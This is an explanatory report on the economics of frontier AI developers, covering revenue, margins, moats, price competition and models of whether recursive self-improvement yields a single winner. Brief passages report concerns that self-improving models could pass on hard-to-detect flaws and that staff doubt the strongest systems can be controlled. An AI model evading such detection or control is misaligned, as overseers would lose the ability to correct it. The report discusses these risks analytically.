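# Can frontier AI developers earn durable profits?

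## What frontier developers sell and what a durable profit would be

A frontier developer, also called a lab, is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability available. The best-known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Each new generation of models costs billions of dollars to create, and rivals often match it within months. Anthropic's revenue still rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $33.2 billion between January and September 2026, according to Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026). People who know the business well disagree about whether Anthropic or any other developer will keep much of that money.

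### What customers pay for

Nearly everything a frontier developer sells is access to a model that stays on machines the developer owns or rents. Individuals mostly buy subscriptions at a fixed monthly price. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's note.

Businesses and programmers more often connect their own software to the model and pay per token, a small piece of text or other data that the model reads or writes. Prices vary widely between developers. In May 2026, a million input tokens cost $5 on Claude Opus 4.7 and $0.43 from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, according to the LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* (2026).

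Developers also sell agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, opening files, running code and checking results. Most of this work is also billed by the token, but it uses tokens faster. An agent that reads two million tokens during a job costs $10 in input alone at the Opus price, while a single question might cost a fraction of a cent. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said revenue was growing partly because customers deploy more agents and each task uses more tokens. The analyst also said that businesses account for roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and called that revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Customers who pay by the token with no minimum commitment can move their work elsewhere from one month to the next.

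### What it costs

Training cost is what a developer spends to create a model before selling it. It covers the final training run, the experiments that led up to it (including the failures) and the researchers' pay. Inference cost is the computing cost of running the finished model for customers. Training cost doesn't depend on how many people use the model, but inference cost rises with every request.

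Serving customers and developing models compete for the same chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that, of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at least $5.9 billion to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs all its computing as one pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

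A frontier developer also has to predict demand, because it typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, which has to start paying when the planes arrive, whether or not it has passengers to fill them.

### Revenue, margin and durable profit

In this report, a durable profit is a return above the cost of capital that remains after a developer pays for its next models and that competition does not remove within a few years. The cost of capital is the return investors could expect elsewhere at similar risk. If that is 12% a year, a developer that has raised $50 billion must earn more than $6 billion a year to make a profit in this sense.

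Revenue growth is a long way from that, since a company can grow very fast by selling below cost.

Gross margin is a closer measure of profit. It is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before subtracting research and training. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated it for OpenAI during the four months of 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, a gross margin of about 30%. After they also subtracted staff, marketing and office costs, almost nothing was left, even before research costs.

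The margin depends heavily on how the accounts treat free users. Free use took 40 to 50% of OpenAI's inference computing, and Sevilla and colleagues counted it as a cost of serving. Counting it as marketing instead would roughly double the margin without changing total spending. Anthropic's 85% for the first half of 2026 excludes free use, so it isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 30%.

One quarter's profit or loss is also weak evidence about long-run profitability. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, revenue rose 47% but the company lost $567 million. Strauss and O'Reilly attribute the swing mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing, bought at well above the usual price, and a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares. Without the donations charge, the company would have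 made a profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

### Profitable models, unprofitable company

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei have both argued that annual losses hide a healthy business, because each model earns back its own cost while the company is already paying for a much bigger successor. In the version Dubach describes in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Amodei supposes that each model earns twice its training cost.

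In a hypothetical example, each model earns double its training cost, after inference costs, in the year after training. Each new model costs five times as much to train as the last until year 4, when training costs stop rising.

| Year | Current model earns | Next model costs | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing yet | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $5 billion | −$3 billion |
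| 3 | $10 billion | $25 billion | −$15 billion |
| 4 | $50 billion | $25 billion | +$25 billion |

Every model earned twice what it cost to train, but the company still lost more each year until training costs levelled off. In general, if a model earns *m* times its training cost and its successor costs *a* times as much to train, the company's profit for the year is (*m* − *a*) times the current model's training cost. The company loses money whenever *a* is greater than *m*, even if each model earns more than it cost to train.

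The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the newest model will do as well as the earlier ones. If the $25 billion model earns back only half its cost, because the improvement disappoints or a rival matches it early, the developer loses $12.5 billion, about twice the combined profit of the first two models. Dubach names both risks and adds that open-weight models (ones whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) shorten the time a developer can charge a premium for an expensive model.

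The profit in year 4 depends on training costs leveling off for every developer. A developer that holds back while its rivals continue will soon be selling an outdated model. For that developer, the next model is closer to a recurring business expense than an optional investment.

A model pays for itself if its monthly gross profit, multiplied by the number of months before a rival or successor displaces it, exceeds its training cost plus the return investors require. Sevilla and colleagues put GPT-5's gross profit at about $2 billion over four months, or half a billion a month, and OpenAI's research spending in the four months before release at about $5 billion. At that rate GPT-5 needed ten months to break even, but it was displaced after four, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably passed it within three.

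This calculation is rough because it relies on press reports about OpenAI's finances and, as the paper acknowledges, research spending can't be cleanly assigned to one model. Some of that $5 billion surely helped develop GPT-5's successors, and some earlier spending helped develop GPT-5. Still, the ratio of earnings to cost is 0.4, far below the 2 that Amodei's example requires, so different accounting choices seem unlikely to close the gap.

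### Where lasting profits usually come from

In most industries, high profits attract competitors who push them back down. Where this doesn't happen, there is usually an identifiable reason, and investors call it a moat. The usual candidates are these:

- Scale protects a company when its costs per customer fall as it grows, or when entry costs so much that the market has room for only a few firms.
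- Switching costs are the trouble and expense a customer faces in moving to a rival, such as rewriting software or retraining staff.
- Network effects make a product more valuable to each user as others join, as when developers wrote for Windows because the users were there and users bought Windows for the programs.
- Secrets give an advantage for as long as rivals can't find out or work out how something is done.
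- Patents give an inventor a legal right to exclude others for a limited term, in exchange for publishing the invention.
- Brand lets a company charge more, or win customers more cheaply, when buyers can't easily tell the products apart.
- Access to capital keeps rivals out if they cannot raise the same sums.

A chatbot's memory of past conversations is a switching cost, though it can be mistaken for a network effect. It makes the chatbot harder for a user to leave, but the chatbot doesn't get better for that user when other people sign up. Memory therefore helps a developer keep its customers but doesn't attract its competitors' customers.

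### One winner or thin margins

Some people expect a single company to win the market. They think AI systems will soon do the research that produces better AI systems, which will then do that research faster (recursive self-improvement), so a small lead will grow. Anthropic was making a similar claim to investors by early 2023. In a pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained and AIwire (2023) quoted, it predicted that companies with the best 2025/26 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

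Those subsequent cycles are only now beginning, so the prediction could still come true. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to automate its own research and a claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. That claim implies that Anthropic hasn't left its rivals behind yet.

Others expect developers to have similar models and thin margins. The best-known early statement of this view is a memo by Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, that circulated inside the company in April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad of the research firm SemiAnalysis published the leaked text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023), with a note that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

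Sernau thought that Google and OpenAI were both losing to volunteers. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in March, and within weeks outsiders were adapting it on ordinary hardware with low-rank adaptation. This method leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of corrections, up to several thousand times smaller than a full update. One university team produced a chatbot called Koala for $100, and in more than half of comparisons people either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce" and that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Sernau also considered secrecy hopeless because researchers kept leaving for competitors and taking what they knew with them.

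The $100 figure is misleading because it paid for adjustments to a model that Meta had trained at its own expense. Some of the other cheap chatbots also learned from people's conversations with ChatGPT. The cost of building on other developers' work is a poor guide to the cost of developing a leading model. The forecast about customers has also proved inaccurate, as Anthropic's revenue shows. Sernau's remarks on departing researchers and the difficulty of keeping methods secret have proved much more accurate.

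Two years later the technology analyst Benedict Evans reached a similar conclusion, even though he thought the cost of entry was rising steeply and Sernau had thought it was falling to one person with a laptop. The four largest cloud companies had spent more than $200 billion on infrastructure in 2024 and planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025. Evans wrote in *The Deep Research problem*, a February 2025 essay, that the labs had "no moat or defensibility except access to capital". *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he repeated the argument at a London conference that May and said models were becoming commodities, interchangeable goods that buyers choose on price. He argued that an entrant needed only money, and DeepSeek had shown that about $1.6 billion was enough.

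Evans wrote in the 2025 essay that the labs' products had found a real market only in coding and marketing. Coding proved to be a very large market. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, much of Anthropic's growth since then has come from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Some investors therefore rate the business highly. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gave the company 8.2 out of 10 on a scorecard in which the durability of its moat counts for a fifth, though the score reflects the analysts' judgement and can't be checked yet.

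In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), Evans counted about half a dozen organisations with roughly equivalent models, overtaking one another every few weeks, and knew of no mechanism that would give one of them a permanent lead. He thought this could change if models kept learning from their users or if one company had data that no other could get. He also raised the possibility that AI will become like airliners and advanced chips, where each generation costs so much more than the last that only a few producers survive. Evans didn't claim to know whether those survivors would earn high or low margins, so his argument that no developer has a lasting advantage doesn't establish that none will make a profit.

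### What would settle it

Much of the disagreement is about *g*, *T* and *K*, and different kinds of evidence bear on each. Economic theory predicts what happens to *g*, the monthly gross profit, when several firms sell nearly the same thing, but establishing whether their models are nearly the same requires measuring capability. Those measurements also give the length of a lead in months, which is a rough lower limit on *T*, since customers may stay for a while after a rival has caught up.

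It is harder to determine why a lead lasts as long as it does. Imitation experiments can test how much of a model a rival could rebuild from its outputs. Labour data can show how often researchers change employers, and court records can show what the law stops them from taking with them. This evidence can establish that knowledge reaches rivals, but it will seldom show by how many months that shortens the lead.

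Prices and customer spending are the most direct evidence on *g*, though large buyers may not pay the list price. If only a few developers survive, *g* also depends on whether they can keep prices high by watching and matching each other's prices. The best guide to that is experience in other industries.

Company accounts show all three quantities together, but only for a short period, and among the standalone developers only Anthropic has audited accounts that do so. Valuations and training budgets cover the longest horizon, but they reflect how much profit investors and managers expect, and either group can be wrong.

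## The argument that self-improving AI leaves one winner

The argument is that better models speed up AI research, which widens the gap between the developer with the best model and its rivals. On this view, a wide enough gap gives the leader lasting market power, because customers have no comparable alternative and rivals can't earn enough to catch up.

Any one of these steps could fail even if the others hold. Research might speed up at every lab at once and leave the gaps between them unchanged. A developer might also stay ahead for years but earn little from its lead if most customers are happy with a cheaper model that is nearly as good.

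Anthropic is betting on the first step. Its prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, makes "closing the loop" (having Claude build its own successors) the core business plan. The accompanying warning that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals is more modest than the prediction in its 2023 pitch deck. A company can expect to lose without self-improvement and also expect every surviving rival to have it, in which case closing the loop would be a requirement for staying in business.

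Anthropic also lists self-improvement among its risks. Models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A developer that stops to check its models loses some of its lead.

### How much of the research AI already does

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is based on the number of lines of code, not their quality.

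In March, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with their output without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and points to research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Some of Anthropic's tests come closer to research. With each release, the company gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. But people choose the goal and the measure of success in this test, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup of real training.

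Choosing what to try next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had started on an unproductive detour, and asked its models to suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could help researchers avoid some unproductive detours, but these results don't suggest that it could replace a good researcher.

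OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents finish a research task without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian-language news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

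| Research task | Share that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI cautioned that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If people learn which tasks suit the agents, the success rate rises even if the agents don't improve. People also still step in often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the first report in the series, published in September, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

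Most of the important ideas still come from people. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. The researchers who work on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the central ideas they named.

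OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with agents do about as much as ten without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That gain is large but well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported.

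Faster research should eventually make models improve faster, but so far the evidence of that is faint. OpenAI has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on that version since August 2025, while the research group Epoch AI estimates that the field has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but the two figures cover different periods and models. Meanwhile, OpenAI's use of agents per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October.

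Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents an earlier acceleration, which seems to have come from the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, before agents could do much research alone. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. These measurements may lag, since much of the work agents did this autumn will only affect models released in 2027.

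The strong form of the first premise, that AI systems do nearly all the research, is still a forecast. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If both companies are roughly on schedule, they will automate their research at about the same time. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each frontier lab will grow to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

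### Computing power as the limit

Speeding up part of a process speeds up the whole by less, because the rest still takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, a speedup of about 3.6. Even if that 80% took no time, the speedup would only be fivefold. Anthropic has already run into this, since its people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

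An AI reviewer may remove that bottleneck, but limited computing power will be harder to overcome. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips no matter how quickly the code is written. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects that if AI systems come to build their successors, the supply of computing power and the discovery of more efficient ways to use it will determine the pace of progress.

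OpenAI's experience last summer suggests that its researchers already have more ideas than they have chips to test. In August the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and over the following week the chips allocated to them for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, according to OpenAI's September report.

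The agents themselves also use computing. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's real cost is presumably lower, but those chips could have run experiments or served customers instead.

A shortage of chips weakens the link between having the best model and doing the fastest research, because a rival with a slightly worse model and twice the chips might well learn more in a month. But the shortage doesn't defeat the argument for a single winner, because a leader can use its revenue to buy chips. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. A leader's advantage could then compound through spending on chips, even if its models contribute little to research.

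### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

The second premise is partly a matter of mathematics, and a simple model shows what it requires. This is an illustration and not an estimate. Let *A* be a developer's capability, and suppose that it grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*ʳ

Here *c* sets the pace and depends on things like computing power. The exponent *r* measures how strongly current capability speeds up further progress, after allowing for the remaining discoveries getting harder. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, six months behind. The table shows the leader's capability divided by the follower's, with *c* equal to 1 a year and the leader starting at *A* = 1.

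| Time since the leader started | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 12 months | 1.44 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 18 months | 1.36 | 1.65 | 4.00 |
| 21 months | 1.33 | 1.65 | 9.00 |

The lag is six months in every cell. When *r* is below 1, growth slows in percentage terms, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls over time. At exactly 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant. Above 1, each improvement makes the next one come proportionally faster, so the ratio grows until the gap is enormous. With *r* = 1.5, the formula gives infinite capability after two years, but something it leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would limit growth before then.

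So AI can speed up AI research a great deal without widening anyone's lead. For a lead to widen, progress has to be faster than exponential, meaning the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising.

A follower also learns from the leader, by studying its products and hiring its staff among other ways. Suppose *r* = 1 and the follower closes the gap at a rate *s* on top of its own research:

d*A*(follower)/d*t* = *cA*(follower) + *s*[*A*(leader) − *A*(follower)]

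The relative gap, *G*, is the fraction by which the follower falls short of the leader. The *c* terms cancel because they speed up both developers equally, leaving d*G*/d*t* = −*sG*. With *s* = 1 a year, a 20% gap shrinks to about 7% in a year. This holds however fast the field is moving. A tenfold increase in *c* would make both models far better, but the relative gap would close at the same rate.

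When *r* is above 1, a self-improving leader can still outpace a follower that copies it. A small gap widens once (*r* − 1) times the leader's growth rate exceeds *s*. With *r* = 1.5 and *s* = 1, the leader's growth rate must exceed 2 a year, which would multiply its capability more than sevenfold in twelve months. Below that rate, the follower keeps catching up.

In a middle case, *r* is still 1 but the leader has more chips, so its *c* exceeds the follower's by an amount *D*. The gap then settles at *D*/(*s* + *D*). If *D* is 0.25 and *s* is 1, the follower ends up 20% behind. The lead is permanent only if the leader keeps outspending its rival, which makes it much less valuable than a lead that grows by itself.

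Nobody has measured *r* or *s* well enough to say which case applies. Capability also has no natural unit, so even the 20% depends on the scale. The model is mainly useful for sorting evidence, for example by showing that a rise in research speed shared by all labs is almost no evidence of who will win.

### RAND's conditions for lasting dominance

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks a similar question about two blocs of countries competing over artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any work a person can). Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance without a large outside shock.

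Sytsma follows three gaps between the blocs, each measured as the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so that zero means parity:

- The technology gap is the difference in how good the AI systems are. It fades as knowledge spreads and widens as the leader learns from running more systems.
- The deployment gap is the difference in how much of the economy uses them. It fades as the leader's market fills up and widens with the technology gap, since better systems are useful in more places.
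- The hardware gap is the difference in chips, data centres and power. It fades as the follower builds and widens with income, since the richer bloc can buy more. When the leader's hardware can't support its intended deployment, the shortage holds deployment back.

Some versions include a fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as factories, which adjusts slowly. The slow adjustment delays the effect on incomes but can't stabilise gaps that would otherwise grow.

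The leader starts with a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades. Whether its lead survives depends on a comparison of rates. Let *d* be the rate at which the technology gap fades and *u* the rate at which the deployment gap fades. Let *β* be the strength of learning from deployment and *ρ* the strength with which better technology increases deployment. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps grow without limit if

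*βρ* > *du*

Sytsma illustrates this with a case in which *d* and *u* are both 0.2 a year and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. Then *βρ* is 0.81 and *du* is only 0.04, so even a small head start grows. In this example, the leader's systems improve with use and the improvements attract more use, without AI doing any research on itself. This flywheel is a serious alternative to self-improvement as a route to dominance, and companies with many users often claim to have one.

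If better AI speeds up its own improvement enough, the technology gap stops fading and *d* becomes negative. The condition then holds automatically. Scarce hardware usually slows the leader, but it can protect a leader that reinvests its extra income in chips fast enough. If *μ* is the strength of that reinvestment and *k* is the rate at which the hardware gap fades, the condition becomes *βμ* > *d*(*k* − *μ*).

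Sytsma then runs thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The share of runs that end in dominance is a poor guide to the probability of dominance, because it depends largely on the ranges chosen. The technology feedback runs from −0.30 (the gap fades) to +0.50 (it feeds itself), with every value equally likely, so five-eighths of the draws start with a self-reinforcing technology lead. *β* and *ρ* each run from 0 to 1, although Sytsma says they have no empirical precedent. The fading rates never exceed 0.30 and 0.36, so *du* is at most 0.108, and *βρ* exceeds 0.108 in about 65% of draws. With plentiful hardware, the ranges alone therefore ensure that at least 86% of the draws lead to divergence.

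The upper limit of +0.50 also depends on a guess about how much of the leader's advantage survives copying, which is the point the two sides disagree about. Sytsma starts from estimates that software progress doubles the effective computing power of AI every six months, or 1.4 a year in natural logarithms, and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that half of the extra progress counts towards technology quality and that a quarter of the leader's advantage survives copying. Multiplying the extra progress by these two fractions gives about 0.53, which is rounded down to 0.50.

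Sytsma presents the results as patterns, not forecasts, and lists the assumptions behind them: AI can replace human labour perfectly, nobody loses control of it, and the feedback strengths never change. If followers catch up faster when they are further behind, the leader's advantage becomes large but no longer grows without limit.

The model describes rival blocs, so its results may not apply to companies. Knowledge probably spreads faster between labs in the same city than between hostile blocs, which would make *d* larger. More importantly, Sytsma assumes competitive markets and measures income, so in this model a bloc can become a hundred times richer than its rival while none of its AI developers earns an unusual profit.

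### Selling a rival the means to catch up

If a developer sells access to a model that is good at AI research, rivals can use it to catch up. Suppose a leader spends five years developing three generations of models, and the third is an excellent AI researcher. Once the leader sells access to the third, a competitor can start from the same place and use it to help build a fourth, without having paid for the first two. On this view, self-improvement makes it easier to follow the leader, because each new model it sells can do more of the work that a follower needs done.

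The objection is strong but incomplete, because the follower still needs chips, a good model of its own to improve and people who know what to ask for. It also pays the leader for every token, so part of its research budget becomes the leader's revenue. The leader can ban customers from using its model to develop a rival, or limit how much one customer may buy, though it would have to tell that work apart from ordinary programming.

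The leading developer could also keep its best model to itself. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, Axios reported on 24 November 2026, citing more than two dozen people. Their reason was safety, as many doubted that anyone could control the strongest systems well enough to release them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may hold back releases even when doing so is costly. The unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones, and one option under discussion is to offer them only through business, scientific and mathematical applications, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

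Whatever the motive, withholding a model would slow copying. In the simple model above, cutting *s* from 1 to 0.25 a year would mean that a 20% gap shrinks to about 16% after twelve months instead of 7%. Knowledge would then leak only through departing staff, theft of the model and whatever rivals can infer from the developer's published results.

Withholding models is expensive, though. If a leader is six months ahead of its rival and releases its models six months late, customers see two equally good products. The leader earns nothing directly from its best model, while the chips it uses for internal research still cost as much. Withholding is profitable only if the leader can use the time to build a much larger lead, or can sell something the model makes, such as a drug or a piece of software, without selling the model. A developer with huge computing commitments may not be able to wait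 long for either.

### From the best model to lasting market power

Self-improvement might even make competing models more alike. AI researchers at different labs would search for better training methods with similar chips and largely the same public data. If there is a limit to how good those methods can get, the labs will approach it by different routes and end up with software that performs about equally well. In the simple model, too, *r* falls below 1 once improvements run out, and a delay of a few months stops mattering. Customers could then choose by price, however much they value the technology.

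How long that takes matters, because a leader with the only model of its kind for several months could use the revenue to secure chips or long contracts. Developers also hold data that their rivals' AI can't rediscover, such as records of how millions of people use their coding tools. That advantage could last even if every developer used the same training methods. Most of the profit would then come from a developer's existing customers and the data they produce, and little from the model's intelligence.

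For now, Anthropic describes its business to investors as dependent on new models, which drive usage and therefore revenue. It says that staying at the frontier requires a constant, overlapping series of releases (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Mowshowitz attributed the company's slower growth in the third quarter mostly to customers disliking several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them, though some people blamed seasonal effects. If Mowshowitz is right, a few months of weaker models were enough to lose Anthropic business, and its earlier lead did little to protect it.

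## What economic theory predicts for prices among similar models

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand worked out how a price war between two sellers of identical products would end. Suppose two developers have models that do a task equally well, each spends $2 on computing to serve it, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $5, either can take the whole market by charging $4.99, and the other will then charge $4.98. Undercutting is profitable at any price above $2, but every sale below $2 loses money, so both end up charging $2, the marginal cost (the cost of serving one more task).

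At that price, both developers cover their inference costs but recover none of their training costs. This is true whether training cost $1 billion or $10 billion. Training is a sunk cost, meaning the money is gone whatever the developer does next. A developer that charged more to recover it would lose every customer.

In Bertrand's model, two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost, which is why economists call the result a paradox. In an older model by Antoine Augustin Cournot, firms choose how much to sell instead of what to charge, and the price falls towards cost only gradually as more firms enter. Bertrand's result holds only if the products are identical, the firms have equal costs, either firm can serve everyone, and customers can switch freely. His model also assumes that firms compete only once, but rivals that compete repeatedly might learn to avoid a price war.

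*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described the AI market as close to Bertrand competition. Many observers believed that the leading labs' prices barely covered their variable costs, and users preferred the top-ranked model to the runner-up only about 55% of the time. That description doesn't fit Anthropic in the first half of 2026, when its gross margin was 85%. The figure excludes free use, but the fit would be poor even if free use were included. At that margin, a task that cost $2 to serve would sell for about $13. At least one of Bertrand's conditions must not hold, and how long the margin lasts depends on which one.

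### What a better model is worth

Suppose now that a task is worth $10 to the buyer when the leader's model does it and $9 when the rival's does, and that either model costs $2 to serve. The rival can cut its price to $2, which would leave the buyer $7 better off. The leader has to offer at least as good a deal, so it can charge no more than $3:

leader's highest price = rival's marginal cost + (value with the leader's model − value with the rival's model)

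The leader's margin is $1 a task. If the gap in value were ten cents, its highest price would be $2.10 and its margin ten cents, even though the buyer would still get something worth about $10. The margin depends on the difference between the models and hardly at all on how useful they are, so AI could become enormously valuable while its developers earn very little. Any extra serving cost also comes out of the margin, which would fall from $1 to 40 cents if the better model cost $2.60 to serve.

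A developer that serves 500 million tasks a month at a margin of $1 per task recovers a $5 billion training cost in ten months. At a margin of ten cents per task, it needs more than eight years, which is much longer than any developer's lead has lasted.

A small difference in test scores can mean a large difference in value. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61% of these jobs, while one at 98% finishes about 36%. If a finished job is worth $100, the better model is worth about $24 more per attempt. On a short, easy task, both models nearly always succeed, so the difference in value almost disappears.

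A developer that charges a single price may earn the most by giving up the easier tasks. Suppose customers will pay $1 more for the leading model than for its rivals on the harder half of tasks, and ten cents more on the other half. Suppose also that several rivals keep their price at $2 per task, and that each task costs the leader $2 to serve. If the leader charges $3, it wins only the harder half of tasks and earns an average of 50 cents across all tasks in the market. If it charges $2.10, it sells to everyone but earns only ten cents per task.

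### Why few companies can mean thin margins

A company that expected a price war like Bertrand's would never pay to train a competing model. Companies enter only while they expect gross profit to cover the training cost, and this limits how many the market can hold. In a textbook version of Cournot's model, where customers spend a fixed total of *S* a year and each firm spends *K* a year on training, the number of firms that can break even is

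√(*S*/*K*)

If total sales *S* are $100 billion and each firm's training cost *K* is $4 billion, the market has room for five firms. Each has a gross margin of 20%, earns $4 billion in gross profit and spends all of it on training. None of the five makes a durable profit, even though the industry is concentrated and its gross margins are respectable. Fiercer price competition would leave fewer firms, and under Bertrand competition only one could survive.

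If customers' spending grew to $400 billion and training costs (*K*) stayed the same, the market would have room for ten firms, each with a 10% gross margin. But developers choose how much to spend on training, and a bigger market gives them a reason to spend more, since a better model can then win more revenue. If *K* also quadruples, to $16 billion, the market still has room for only five firms. The economist John Sutton called costs that firms choose in this way endogenous sunk costs, and developed the idea in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (Shaked and Sutton, 1987) argued that some industries must stay concentrated for this kind of reason, however large the economy becomes.

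Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, had already shown that when products differ in quality, there may be an upper limit on how many firms can coexist. The example above helps explain why. If a third developer enters with a model that makes the task worth only $5, that model leaves buyers $3 better off even when priced at its cost of $2. The second-best model can leave them $7 better off, so nobody chooses the third. Doubling the number of buyers doesn't help the third developer, because the new buyers make the same choice.

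*Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* explains that this limit disappears if buyers differ enough in what they will pay for quality. AI buyers probably differ that much. A company sorting customer emails may be happy with a model that a drug researcher would find useless, particularly if it is much cheaper to run. So the theory gives a better reason to expect few developers at the frontier than few developers overall.

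Copying also weakens the argument. *Managing Spillovers* models firms that benefit from one another's research. In the model, the minimum level of market concentration falls as that benefit grows and eventually reaches zero. Cheap copying would then reduce the leader's profit on each sale and let more competitors into the market.

Korinek and Vipra estimated that computing spending on frontier systems grew about threefold a year over 15 years. They noted that this growth quickly reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But the market is also growing, and they couldn't say whether it or spending would grow faster. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) examines how much a developer should spend on training, but it assumes a monopolist and acknowledges that competition could change the answer.

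### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, the condition is that

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

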